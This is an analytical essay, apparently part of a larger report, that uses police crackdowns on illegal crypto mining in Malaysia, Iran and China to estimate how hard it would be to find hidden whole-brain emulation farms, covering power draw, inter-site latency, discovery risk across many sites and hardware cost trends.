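Malaysian police find illegal mining computers by looking for stolen electricity. They seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026 and arrested 629 people, according to ChinaTechNews' *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). *Illegal crypto mining costs TNB RM4.57b* reports a separate count from the energy ministry, which listed 13,827 premises that used power illegally for mining between 2020 and August 2025 in a written reply to parliament. These premises cost the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, RM4.57 billion, or over $1 billion.

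The average raid found 25 machines. An Iranian official quoted in Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran's power shortage* (2025) says each machine draws 2 to 3.5 kilowatts, so a typical Malaysian site draws perhaps 50 to 87 kilowatts. Some raids cover several addresses, so the individual sites are smaller. In Manjung, police took 61 machines from nine premises, about seven from each.

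Many investigations start with a complaint. In Perlis, public reports of power disruptions led police to 259 machines in seven premises (The Sun Daily, *Police bust illegal bitcoin mining, seize RM958,000 in equipment*, 2026). The Manjung raids followed reports of electricity theft, which detectives and the utility's engineers investigated (The Sun Malaysia, *Police seize 61 bitcoin machines in Manjung electricity theft crackdown*). Investigators also fly drones that detect unusual heat and carry handheld sensors that detect abnormal power use. Ngo (2025), in *Malaysia cracks down on illegal Bitcoin miners after $1B in stolen electricity*, adds that some cases begin when neighbours complain of strange birdsong, which turns out to be a recording miners play to cover the noise of their fans.

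Theft also leaves a gap in the utility's accounts. For any stretch of the network, engineers can calculate

$$\text{stolen energy} \approx \text{energy sent} - \text{energy billed} - \text{ordinary line losses}$$

If a transformer supplies 200 homes that average one kilowatt each, adding a 75-kilowatt site with a bypassed meter leaves more than a quarter of the transformer's power unbilled. An engineer can then check each building with a sensor to find the site.

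Even so, discovery can take a long time. The ministry's figures imply an average loss of about RM330,000 per site. At half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, roughly what a Malaysian business pays, that is 660,000 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a 75-kilowatt site for a year. The Perlis case suggests a longer period, since police put the loss there at RM15.55 million, or RM60,000 per machine, and a 3-kilowatt machine would take about four and a half years to use that much electricity. However, the utility may have assumed a long period of theft or counted machines that the owners had since removed. By contrast, Deutsche Welle's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that 71 machines in four rented premises in Johor had run for only about a month before police arrived in July 2026.

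The raids have not ended illegal mining in Malaysia. The country recorded 2,399 cases in 2023 and 2024 together, then 1,800 in the first half of 2025, three times the earlier monthly rate. Akmal, a deputy minister quoted by the news site The Vibes, blamed the high price of bitcoin. Better detection would also raise the count, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

### Iran

Iran has a stronger reason to search, because its power stations can't meet demand. Its government was using spies to find machines in homes and mosques, according to Fortune (2021). The state power company, Tavanir, reported in 2021 that it had identified 5,380 unauthorised farms and seized 216,758 pieces of hardware, according to the crypto news site Forkast. That is about 40 pieces per farm. Blockworks' *It's Over 9,000* describes an earlier group of 1,620 farms that together used 250 MW, or about 150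 kW each.

*Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown* (Iran International, 2025) reports Tavanir's count of 240,000 machines seized in three years and its estimate that about 700,000 illegal ones were still running, using roughly 2,000 MW. Tavanir was seizing about 80,000 machines a year, or 11% of the number still running. At that rate the average machine would run for nine years before Tavanir seized it, longer than most stay profitable.

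A few months later, an internet outage during the conflict with Israel allowed a second estimate. Mining machines stop when they lose their connection, and national electricity demand fell by 2,400 MW. Tavanir attributed the whole drop to more than 900,000 illegal mining machines. That is probably too many, since a war also closes offices and factories, and the company has a motive to blame miners for blackouts. The figures imply a plausible 2.7 kilowatts per machine, but this doesn't confirm the count if Tavanir calculated it by dividing the drop in demand by a typical machine's consumption.

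Illegal mining seems to have grown despite the seizures. Fortune reported that 85% of Iranian mining was unlicensed in 2021, and that the 50 licensed centres used 209 MW. If the 85% refers to power, illegal miners were using about 1,200 MW then, compared with Tavanir's figure of 2,000 MW for 2025. Operators who hid ran much smaller farms than licensed ones did. The licensed centres averaged about 4 MW each, nearly 30 times the size of the illegal farms in the Blockworks report.

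Tips matter at least as much in Iran as in Malaysia. Iran International quotes Tavanir's deputy director as saying that sites are hard to find, especially in large industrial areas, and that public cooperation is crucial. Tavanir pays up to 200 million tomans (about $2,300) for a report. In Ahvaz, neighbours complained about falling voltage, and the local utility found 108 machines in an abandoned factory. Investigators are also suspicious of high electricity use and surveillance cameras at an apparently empty building.

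Recent news suggests that the problem persists. *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (Combs, 2026) reports that officials were still offering rewards in June. *İran polisi* (Odoğlu, 2026) reports that police seized 7,556 machines in four months. That is a much slower pace than Tavanir's 80,000 a year, though the police total may leave out machines that the power company found.

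The table gives the size of these sites, assuming 2 to 3.5 kilowatts per machine.

| Case | Machines | Sites | Machines per site | Power per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, 2022 to May 2026 | 75,578 | 3,049 raids | 25 | 50–87 kW |
| Perlis, Malaysia | 259 | 7 | 37 | 74–130 kW |
| Johor, Malaysia | 71 | 4 | 18 | 36–62 kW |
| Manjung, Malaysia | 61 | 9 | 7 | 14–24 kW |
| Iran, 2021 | 216,758 | 5,380 | 40 | 81–141 kW |
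| Alborz, Iran, March to June 2025 | 168 | 26 | 6 | 13–23 kW |
| Ahvaz, Iran, July 2025 | 108 | 1 | 108 | 216–378 kW |

### China

China, which had been the world's largest producer, banned mining outright in 2021. Its share of world mining was 46% in April of that year, down from over 65% a year earlier, according to the crypto news site ForkLog. Cambridge researchers then measured a share of zero in July and August, but 30.47 exahashes per second in September (an exahash is 10^18 guesses), as Forkast reported. By January 2022 China had 21.1% of the world total. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) attributes the recovery to a sudden rise in covert mining.

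Miners could hardly have built that much capacity in a month. More likely, many of them had kept their machines running over the summer and disguised their locations, and the zero was a measurement error.

Estimates from late 2025 still put China third in the world for Bitcoin mining, four years after it banned the practice. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) gives it 14.1% of the world total, or about 145 exahashes per second. The analytics firm CryptoQuant puts the share at 15% to 20%, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis (2025). If the machines use 20 to 30 joules per trillion hashes, a reasonable range for a mixed fleet, 145 exahashes per second takes 2,900 to 4,400 MW. That is enough power for at least 110 emulations at 26 MW each.

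Local officials may well know about some of this mining. A Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025) describes individuals and companies taking advantage of cheap electricity and a boom in data centres in energy-rich provinces. A Chinese lawyer, Liu Honglin, told Reuters that "you simply cannot stop such activities completely" and expected the government to relax its policy. Enforcement has not stopped entirely, and Miner Weekly's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reported rumours of police raids in the region. The Chinese figure is best read as an upper limit on what a determined search would miss, because it may include mining that officials already know about.

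### Why the miners can be counted

Bitcoin itself reveals how much mining goes on in the world. Its software sets a difficulty *D*, and a guess wins with a probability of 1 in *D* × 2^32. About every two weeks the software adjusts *D* so that winning guesses arrive ten minutes apart on average. Anyone can therefore work out the total number of guesses per second, *H*, from the public record:

$$H = \frac{D \times 2^{32}}{T}$$

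where *T* is the average time between winning guesses in seconds. A difficulty of 140 trillion and a *T* of 600 give 10^21 guesses per second, about the level the network passed in 2025. A hidden miner can't avoid adding to this total, because a machine that doesn't submit its winning guesses earns nothing.

Each country's share of the total is much less certain. Most miners join pools that share rewards, and the pools can see the internet address each miner connects from. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance extrapolates from a sample of pools that represents less than half of all mining, and most of the sample comes from pools formerly headquartered in China. A miner who connects through a server abroad is counted in the wrong country. According to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026), Hashrate Index combines pool data with data on machine sales and the spread of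 mining firmware. Its estimates therefore depend less on internet addresses, but sales records omit smuggled machines.

No such total would exist for emulations. An emulation doesn't have to submit anything to a public record to be useful to its owner, so a thousand hidden minds could do legal work or suffer abuse without changing any statistic. The Iranian test would fail too, because an emulation would keep running through an internet outage. The nearest substitute is the number of AI chips that nobody can trace, which shows how many emulations somebody could run but not whether anyone is running them.

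Searchers could still estimate the number of hidden sites by comparing two independent searches. If one finds *a* sites, the other finds *b*, and *m* sites appear on both lists, the total is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{a \times b}{m}$$

If meter checks find 200 illegal mines and tips find 100, with 40 on both lists, there are probably about 500 in total, and the two searches have missed 240. Biologists estimate wild animal populations this way. The estimate fails if some sites escape both searches for the same reason, as a quiet site that paid its bills would. It also needs a reasonable number of finds, which a search for a handful of emulation farms might never produce.

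### Where emulation farms would differ

The most important difference between these miners and an emulation farm is theft. Malaysian and Iranian investigators found miners through voltage drops, bypassed meters and unbilled power. A miner who pays a commercial rate for 75 kilowatts causes none of these. The bill would still show steady use around the clock, but as Koopmanschap and Barten found, a 100-kilowatt load looks like that of many ordinary businesses. The raids are good evidence that police can find thieves at this scale, but almost no evidence of how many paying sites they would find. The owner of an emulation farm could easily afford to pay, since electricity is only about 5% of the $40,000 an hour that one emulation would cost.

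Part of China's figure may come from miners in data centres, who presumably pay for their electricity. If so, the largest surviving group of illegal miners is also the one that steals the least power. This could mean that paying for power helps miners avoid detection, but official tolerance would produce the same pattern.

Mining machines also work independently of one another. An owner can put seven in each of nine buildings, as in Manjung, and if police find one building, the rest keep earning. One emulation on H100s needs about 20,000 linked chips and 26 MW, as much power as 350 Malaysian mining sites use. Unless the owner can divide an emulation between buildings, the mining record applies only to hardware hundreds of times more efficient than the H100. Linked chips also need a technician on site, whereas a miner can leave machines unattended for weeks because a broken one costs only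 its own earnings.

Noise and heat carry over better from mining to emulation. AI servers have loud fans, and a drone close to a roof could detect 75 kilowatts of heat. But the drone has to be flown in the right neighbourhood, and in the Malaysian cases investigators often chose the neighbourhood because of a complaint or a report of theft. An owner who rented a well-insulated unit on an industrial estate would have few neighbours who might complain.

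The penalties for mining were also mild. Iranian law allowed confiscation and a fine of up to three times the machines' value. With an 11% chance of seizure each year, the expected cost is at most

$$0.11 \times (1+3) = 0.44$$

of a machine's price per year, which a miner with nearly free power could plausibly earn back. In Malaysia, police made about one arrest for every five raids. Iran is now moving to harsher rules. On 2 December 2026 its parliament approved an article under which illegal miners would pay two to four times the value of the energy they used and lose their equipment, with possible prison for repeat offenders, according to ПРАЙМ's *В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей* (2026).

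Confiscation alone would be a serious threat to anyone running a covert emulation. The chips for one mind would cost about $600 million, or $120 million a year over five years. An 11% annual chance of losing them adds an expected loss of $66 million a year, before any fine or prison sentence. That would discourage someone who wanted cheap labour, but it might not discourage a rich person trying to escape death.

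Governments would probably search harder for a captive mind than for a bitcoin miner, and people would be more willing to report one. Staff who would ignore stolen electricity might report torture. But Iran was already paying informers and had used spies, and most of its illegal miners kept running. Greater motivation to search or report helps less when nobody outside the building has noticed anything.

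The number of targets also matters. At 40 machines per site, Iran's 700,000 illegal miners would occupy about 17,500 sites, so an inspector following up unusual electricity loads had a fair chance of finding one. Ten emulation farms would be far harder to find, and illegal miners would be among the most common false alarms.

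## Whether a farm can be divided among small sites

The chips that run one emulation, unlike bitcoin machines, have to exchange signals constantly, so they must be close enough together for the signals to arrive in time. Separate emulations need no more contact than separate people do, so an owner could keep each one in a different town. Baker and colleagues, writing about AI, say verifiers would need to rule out large, decentralised collections of chips as well as hidden data centres.

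### How far apart the parts of one mind could be

A signal in the brain takes time to travel from one neuron to the next, and an emulation has to reproduce that delay. If the shortest delay between two groups of neurons is *d*, the chips holding one group can run for that long without any news of the other group. They then have to swap signals before they continue. In a real-time emulation, the computing and the swap must both fit within *d*:

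$$C + \frac{L}{v} \le d \quad\Rightarrow\quad L \le v\,(d - C)$$

Here *C* is the time the chips need to compute a duration *d* of brain time, *L* is the length of fibre between them, and *v* is the speed of light in fibre, about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The shortest delays last about 0.1 milliseconds, the same as one step of the five-compartment model. Light covers 20 kilometres of fibre in that time, but the chips may need half the time for arithmetic, which would limit the fibre to 10 kilometres.

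Signals take longer to travel between areas of the cortex than within them. Lober, Diesmann and Kunkel (2026), in *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale simulations of spiking neural networks*, simulated a macaque's visual cortex, with delays as short as 0.1 milliseconds within an area but at least 1 millisecond between areas. Simulators usually assign neurons to processors in turn, which shares the work evenly but forces every processor to contact all the others at every step. Lober and colleagues kept each area's neurons together instead, so the areas had to exchange signals only once every ten steps. Longer delays also helped in an older test described in *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, where a network on two processors ran 7.3 times slower than real time with a shortest delay of 0.125 milliseconds and 1.3 times slower with 1 millisecond.

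Delays between the two halves of the brain are longer still. *Network causality, axonal computations, and Poffenberger* (Innocenti, 2017) gives computed delays of 10 milliseconds between the prefrontal and motor areas of the two hemispheres, 12 to 13 between the parietal areas, and more between the visual areas. Experiments on people suggest that some signals cross faster. People respond to a light on one side only 3 to 5 milliseconds later with the opposite hand than with the hand on the same side. The fastest nerve fibres may explain why this is shorter than the computed delays. An emulation would have to match those fibres, so 3 milliseconds is the safer figure.

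| Where the owner cuts the brain | Shortest delay | Longest fibre, if computing takes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Within one area | 0.1 ms | 10 km |
| Between areas | 1 ms | 100 km |
| Between hemispheres | 3 ms | 300 km |

Real fibre routes wind, and network equipment adds its own delay, so the sites would have to be somewhat closer together than this.

### Traffic and waiting

Zanichelli and colleagues name memory and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating a mammal's brain. One might therefore expect the connection between two sites to become overloaded long before distance mattered. That seems not to happen if the owner cuts the brain where it has few connections. Rosen and Halgren (2022), in *An estimation of the absolute number of axons*, counted the fibres in the corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the hemispheres. They multiplied its average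 cross-section, 689 square millimetres, by a density of 370,000 fibres per square millimetre and got about 260 million. If each fibre carries one signal per second, and 4 bytes identify the sender, the traffic is

$$2.6\times10^{8} \times 4\ \text{bytes} \times 8\ \text{bits} \approx 8.3\ \text{gigabits per second}$$

That is about a fiftieth of what the network connection of a single H100 can carry. Each signal crosses only once, because the receiving site can store the list of synapses the signal reaches.

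Cutting the cortex into more pieces raises the traffic less than one might expect. Rosen and Halgren estimate that 2.4 billion fibres link its 360 areas, which at the same rate would carry 78 gigabits per second in total. If the emulation were spread over 26 sites of 1 MW, each would send about 3 gigabits per second, and a business can lease a line that fast. A second set of fibre tracings gave them only about a third as many fibres, which would mean less traffic. But neurons may fire more than once a second, and the count leaves out signals that pass sideways through the cortex between neighbouring areas. Those signals have some of the shortest delays, so sites holding neighbouring pieces would have to be within about 10 kilometres of each other.

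Waiting may be a bigger problem than data traffic. When Lober and colleagues timed their model on a supercomputer, the processors spent most of the communication phase waiting for the slowest one to finish its step. If each of 20,000 chips takes an average of 50 microseconds per step, with a standard deviation of 10, the slowest will typically finish about 40 microseconds late, so the others wait about 400 microseconds over ten steps. If the chips synchronise only after the tenth step, random delays partly cancel and the wait falls to about 130 microseconds. Delays on ordinary internet connections vary by milliseconds, which is too much for a real-time emulation with neighbouring brain areas at different sites, so its owner would need dedicated fibre.

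The largest recent simulation suggests that software can make up for much of the network delay. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. Their messages averaged only 357 bytes, but network links work best with several kilobytes at a time, so the program bundles messages going the same way. It also sends signals early when the nerve delay leaves time to spare. The simulation ran 59% to 262% faster this way than with standard communication software. But all the nodes were in one machine, and the technique is unproven between cities.

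Splitting one emulation between two sites halves the power at each, to 13 MW on H100s or about 7.5 MW on B300s. Only the B300 sites would fall below the 10 MW line for satellite searches. But the mind stops if either site fails or the authorities find either one, and the company that leases out the fibre knows both addresses. The split also produces a steady stream of data between two buildings, which a single-site emulation does not. One mind per site is therefore a fair assumption for early real-time emulations, but a search that depended on it could miss sites half the expected size or smaller.

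### Running slower than real time

An emulation can run slower than human speed. At a tenth of human speed, the chips do a tenth of the arithmetic each second but still have to store the state of every synapse. Power falls by less than speed does, because a mostly idle server still draws perhaps a third of its full power. 20,000 H100s running at a tenth of human speed would draw about 10 MW.

If the owner slows the emulation further, ordinary server memory can replace the H100s. A real-time emulation needs fast memory because it reads about 11 petabytes per second. At a hundredth of real time, it reads only 110 terabytes per second. Five hundred servers with 4 terabytes of memory each would hold 2 petabytes, the central estimate for one mind, and each would read 0.22 terabytes per second. Their ordinary processors could probably do the arithmetic too, if the software were efficient. At roughly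 1.5 kilowatts each with cooling, the servers would draw 750 kilowatts in total and contain no AI chips.

| Speed | Equipment | Power | Time to live through one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real time | 20,000 H100s | 26 MW | 1 hour |
| One tenth | 20,000 H100s, mostly idle | 10 MW | 10 hours |
| One hundredth | 500 ordinary servers | 0.75 MW | 4 days |
| Paused | 17 storage drives of 122 terabytes | none | – |

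Running the emulation more slowly also allows the servers to be farther apart. At a hundredth of real-time speed, the 1-millisecond delay between brain areas becomes 100 milliseconds, which is long enough for ordinary internet connections across a country. The owner could put 50 servers in each of ten rented units. Each unit would draw 75 kilowatts, about as much as a typical illegal cryptocurrency mining site in Malaysia.

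Running the emulation slowly does not make its labour cheaper. If memory costs $10 per gigabyte and the rest of each server costs $20,000, the 500 servers cost $30 million. Spread over five years, that is about $750 an hour including electricity. But the emulation runs 100 times slower than real time, so an hour of its work costs about $75,000, nearly twice as much as on rented H100s. It also could not hold a conversation with a client, because a reply that takes a person ten seconds would take it 17 minutes.

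Other owners might not mind the wait. A ten-minute test of a drug's effects would take 17 hours. Someone who wanted to outlive their body would not feel slowed down, although the outside world would seem to move much faster.

### What copies of one mind can share

Copies of the same person start with identical wiring, so a farm could store the wiring once and let all of them read it. This saves surprisingly little. If the program stores most numbers in 16 bits and the emulation can learn, each synapse takes about 20 bytes, and only the 4-byte address of the receiving neuron is the same in every copy. The rest records recent signals and learning, which differ from one copy to the next as soon as they start to have different experiences. With 0.68 PB shared and 2.8 PB separate, *n* copies need

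$$0.68 + 2.8\,n\ \text{PB}$$

instead of 3.5*n*. For ten copies that is 29 PB rather than 35. Even the addresses stop matching once the copies grow new connections of their own, as a complete emulation should.

Copies that cannot learn could share far more memory. If the strength of every synapse stays fixed and the model also leaves out short-term changes, each copy needs only about 7 terabytes of its own, for the state of its neurons. Computing speed then sets the limit, and 20,000 H100s could run about four such copies, at 6.5 MW each. Each copy would be a cruder model of the person that forgets everything within seconds or minutes. All four would also have to be in the same building, because they read from the same fast memory. Sharing memory therefore conflicts with hiding the copies by spreading them across sites.

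Feng and colleagues found a way to avoid storing connections, but it would not help a covert farm. Their program regenerates the same connections from a random seed each time a neuron fires. In a test on under 1% of the brain's regions, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. The method works because the connections in their model are random draws that match brain scans statistically, and they never change. Nobody could regenerate a particular person's wiring from a seed, because that person's experiences shaped it.

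### The risk of running many sites

A farm with one mind per site multiplies the number of places where something can go wrong. Suppose that each site has a 2% chance of discovery per year, about what two accomplices would produce if each had a 1% chance of talking. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody finds any of *n* sites in *t* years is

$$(1-0.02)^{nt}$$

| Number of sites | One year | Five years |
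|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 90% |
| 10 | 82% | 36% |
| 50 | 36% | 0.6% |

An owner with 50 sites, each with a 2% chance of being found per year, should expect the authorities to find at least one within a few years. If finding one site doesn't lead them to others, the owner loses about five sites in five years and the other 45 keep running. Putting all 50 minds in one building with the same annual risk would give the same average loss, but the owner would have about a 10% chance of losing everything in that time.

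The calculation depends on independence, which could fail in two ways. One is that a find leads to other sites. The police might trace a shared supplier or bank account, or question an electrician who worked at several sites. If each find has a chance *c* of exposing the whole farm, the chance of avoiding that for *t* years is roughly

$$(1-0.02\,c)^{nt}$$

For 50 sites over five years, this gives 61% if *c* is 10%, and 8% if *c* is 50%. An owner could lower *c* by using separate staff, companies and suppliers for each site, as some spy networks do, but that takes more people and money.

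Alternatively, one event can threaten every site at once, such as a new search method or an informer who knows all the addresses. If the only danger were one such event, with a 2% chance per year, 50 sites would have the same 90% chance of all lasting five years as one site. Shared risks thus raise the chances both that the authorities find no sites and that they find all of them.

Dividing the farm would still be the owner's better choice. Fifty real-time emulations on H100s need 1,300 MW, which would make a single site one of the largest data centres in the world. Even if one discovery in ten exposed the whole farm, 50 small sites would last longer than one large site with an annual risk of discovery above about 10%, and nobody could keep a 1,300 MW site's risk below that.

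### Staff, suppliers and customers

Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller facilities employ fewer people and have a lower public profile. But a divided farm may need more people in total, because every site needs its own technicians. If each of 50 sites employs ten people, and each person has a 0.1% chance of reporting the farm in a year, the chance of at least one report in the first year is 39%. Baker and colleagues note that how much staff interviews would help detection depends on how well the accomplices can lie.

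Only people who know what the machines are doing can report a captive mind. A technician who replaces cables and network cards would see little difference between a cluster running an emulation and one running a chatbot. An owner could tell the technicians that they work for a secretive AI company, and perhaps only two or three people would know the truth. Technicians could still report an unregistered data centre if the law required registration and they knew about the requirement.

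Running 50 emulations would take a million H100s. Buying that many through smugglers would involve dozens or hundreds of deals, and each seller would learn something about the buyer.

A labour farm also has to sell its work, but those sales are weaker evidence of a farm than they would have been before AI could do the same jobs. Fifty copies working 12 hours a day would produce 219,000 hours of work a year, as much as about 120 full-time professionals. A firm that sold that much legal advice without employing any lawyers would once have attracted attention from tax inspectors. Now it could describe itself as an AI company, and few clients would ask what kind of AI it used. Clients might notice that every adviser had the same habits and turns of phrase, but they would expect the same from a chatbot.

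### The copies as witnesses

Unlike a bitcoin miner's computers, an emulation has a human mind and could report its owner or ask for help. A captive lawyer could hide a message in a contract or simply tell a client what was happening. Even a small chance of discovery per conversation adds up. If 50 copies of the lawyer each dealt with ten clients a day, they would have 182,500 conversations a year. If one in 100,000 of those led a client to understand and report the situation, the chance of at least one report in a year would be 84%.

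Copies of one person do not act independently. If the original would never ask for help, perhaps because they chose to be copied and think the copy's life worth living, then probably none of the copies will. If one copy thinks of a way to smuggle out a message, the others may think of it too. The owner would presumably choose someone willing, who may have no complaint to make. The owner could also screen every message with ordinary AI, which costs little compared with the $40,000 an hour for the emulation itself. Or they could restart any copy that tries something from its saved state, so that it does not remember trying. Clever messages might still get past the screening, because the copy would know its own clients and profession well.

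Emulations could also help investigators after a raid. If police found a copy running, it could tell them what work it did and whom it spoke to, and its saved states might contain older memories. A careful owner would tell the copies nothing about the other sites, but this would be harder if the copies worked together, because they would need to know about one another.

Most of these signs disappear if the owner keeps a single copy that has no outside contact. A person who tortures a copy for pleasure, or holds it as a threat against the original, has nothing to sell and no clients to deceive, and only the owner hears the copy's complaints. Running the copy in real time still requires a large site with technicians, at least on today's hardware, but at a hundredth of that speed 500 ordinary servers would be enough, and one or two people could probably look after them. If there are two and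 each has a 1% annual chance of talking, the site would have about a 90% chance of lasting five years. The slow speed does limit the harm, because the captive would live through less than four days for every year of hiding, or about 18 days in five years.

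## How falling hardware costs change what can be hidden

An owner could already run a copy at a hundredth of human speed on 750 kilowatts of ordinary servers. Better hardware will eventually let a full-speed copy run on the same power. How soon depends on the halving time, the number of years it takes for the cost or power of a fixed computation to fall by half. The halving time is shorter for arithmetic than for memory, and an emulation needs its chips mainly for their memory.

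### How fast chips and memory improve

Computing performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's analysis of the AI chips that companies bought each quarter through the end of 2025. At that rate, the cost of an operation halves every 1.7 years, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the halving time since the early 2010s at about 2.5 years.

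Energy per operation falls at a similar pace. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found a gain that halves the energy about every two years. Epoch AI's later overview repeats the 40% but says efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, which is inconsistent because growth of 40% a year doubles it in 2.1 years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a gain of 1.6 times a year, which would halve the energy in 1.5 years, faster than either.

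An emulation would gain less than these figures suggest, because much of the progress came from matrix units and shorter number formats, which brain models can use only partly or not at all. For ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that energy per operation halved every 3.0 years.

Fast memory has become more expensive. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor, cost 35% more in 2025 than in 2023, as taller stacks are harder to make. From 2022 to 2025 the price of DDR4, an ordinary server memory, fell 46%, a rate that halves the price every 3.4 years. All memory prices then surged in 2026, but Ma and Patterson expect the prices of HBM and ordinary memory to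 keep diverging in the long run. HBM prices are uncertain because makers sell it under confidential contracts and, as Stanford's *Memory Prices* warns, the public figures are sparse analyst estimates. But the rise fits Epoch AI's finding that memory grew from 52% to 63% of the component cost of AI chips between early 2024 and late 2025.

Power per gigabyte has fallen more than price. Holding a petabyte takes about 16 MW on H100s and slightly less than half that, 7.6 MW, on B300s, which came out three years later.

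| Quantity | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per operation, AI chips | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |
| Cost per operation, AI chips | since the early 2010s | 2.5 years |
| Energy per operation, leading AI chips | to 2024 | 2 years |
| Energy per operation, 32-bit arithmetic | 2010–2023 | 3.0 years |
| Power per gigabyte of fast memory, H100 to B300 | 2022–2025 | about 2.75 years |
| Cost per gigabyte, DDR4 | 2022–2025 | 3.4 years |
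| Cost per gigabyte, HBM | 2023–2025 | none; the cost rose 35% |

### Why memory sets the pace

The comparison that Zanichelli and colleagues draw between the Earth Simulator of 2004 and El Capitan shows how much memory has fallen relative to speed. The Earth Simulator had about 0.24 bytes of memory for every operation per second, and El Capitan has about 0.003. An event-driven emulation with 2 PB of state and 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s needs about 0.006. A machine with the Earth Simulator's proportions would run out of speed long before it ran out of memory. Anyone using hardware with El Capitan's proportions has to buy about twice as much speed as the emulation needs to get enough memory. The comparison doesn't give a halving time for memory, because it covers whole machines with different budgets.

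Memory chips are also improving more slowly. According to Ma and Patterson, quadrupling the capacity of the 8-gigabit chips introduced in 2014 will take more than ten years, which means a doubling time of more than five years. Quadrupling used to take three to six years.

But memory doesn't have to use as much power as it does in an AI server. Ma and Patterson roughly estimate that a 48 GB stack of HBM4, the 2026 version, draws 40 watts. At that rate, 2 PB would draw 1.7 MW, compared with 15 MW in B300s. LPDDR5, a low-power memory, would hold the same data on 375 kW. Its peak speed would be 6.4 PB per second, a little over half of what a real-time emulation reads, and scattered reads would be much slower. Doing the arithmetic on cores like the H100's would add about 3 MW. A machine designed for emulation might therefore need about 5 MW with today's parts, though it would probably run at less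 than human speed. A covert owner is unlikely to design a custom chip, because doing so is expensive and involves many people.

AI companies may develop hardware suited to emulation for other reasons, because a chatbot writing its answer also needs a lot of memory and little arithmetic, and its chips exchange many small messages. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that reading from main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as reading from memory on the processor chip, so designers want to move main memory and processors closer together. Ma and Patterson expect that building processors into the base of a stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would cut power use by a factor of two to three. They also recommend stacks of flash memory, which would hold ten times as much as HBM. Flash wears out if a program writes to it often, so it could hold an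 emulation's wiring, about a fifth of its data, but not the changing state of its synapses.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The Chinese supercomputer that Feng and colleagues used has 64 GB of HBM and 512 GB of slower DDR5 in each node. A brain model could keep the synapses of rarely firing neurons in the slower memory, although most neurons fire often enough to limit the benefit. If AI demand keeps pushing hardware makers to add memory, the power an emulation needs could fall faster than it has since 2022.

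### When one emulation drops below each threshold

The time until an emulation's power falls to a given threshold is

$$\text{years} = T \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{power now}}{\text{threshold}}\right)$$

where *T* is the halving time. Starting from 26 MW, it takes 1.4 halvings to reach 10 MW, where satellite searches begin to fail. Reaching 1 MW takes 4.7 halvings, 100 kilowatts takes 8.0 and 10 kilowatts takes 11.3. The 26 MW figure describes H100s, so the years run from 2022.

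The table below gives rough calculations for a fast trend with a two-year halving time, like that for energy per operation, and a slow trend with a five-year halving time, like that for memory chip density. Each cell gives the date under the fast trend, then the date under the slow one.

| Level of detail | Power on H100s | 10 MW | 1 MW | 100 kW | 10 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.8 MW | already below | already below | 2028–2037 | 2035–2054 |
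| Five compartments, event-driven | 26 MW | 2025–2029 | 2031–2046 | 2038–2062 | 2045–2079 |
| Slow chemistry at each synapse | 1,100 MW | 2036–2056 | 2042–2073 | 2049–2089 | 2055–2106 |

The fast trend already overstates the decline for the five-compartment model, which would still need about 15 MW on B300s. If its power requirement instead halves every 2.75 years, the rate from the H100 to the B300, the model would need 10 MW in about 2026, 1 MW in 2035, 100 kW in 2044 and 10 kW in 2053. On the same trend, the version with slow chemistry would drop below 10 MW around 2041. A fully detailed electrical model, with 10,000 compartments per neuron, requires so much arithmetic that it would stay above 10 MW until about 2065, even if energy per operation keeps halving every three years.

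The importance of these dates depends on when the first emulation arrives. If it arrives in 2048, in line with Schons's tentative estimate, the five-compartment model would need about 37 kW on the 2.75-year trend and 700 kW on the slow one, so satellites could never pick out a site running one copy. A model with slow chemistry would need about 1.6 MW in 2048 on the 2.75-year trend and 30 MW on the slow one, so satellites could pick it out only if hardware improved slowly. If powerful AI speeds up the neuroscience and the first emulation arrives in 2032, the five-compartment model would need 2 to 7 MW, which is still below the detection threshold but closer to sizes at which a better classifier might work.

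### When a hidden worker would pay for itself

At $40,000 an hour, an emulation costs 200 times as much as a senior professional. Its cost has to halve 7.6 times before it can compete for ordinary skilled work. If its power falls in step with its cost, it will then draw

$$\frac{26\ \text{MW}}{200} = 130\ \text{kilowatts}$$

By this rough calculation, labour farms become profitable only after single copies have become too small for satellites to pick out. Counting from 2026 prices, the 7.6 halvings needed would take until about 2039 at the recent pace for cost per operation, or 2045 at the long-run pace. If the cost followed the price of ordinary server memory, they would take until about 2052. If it followed the 2023–2025 trend in HBM prices, an emulation would never become cheap enough.

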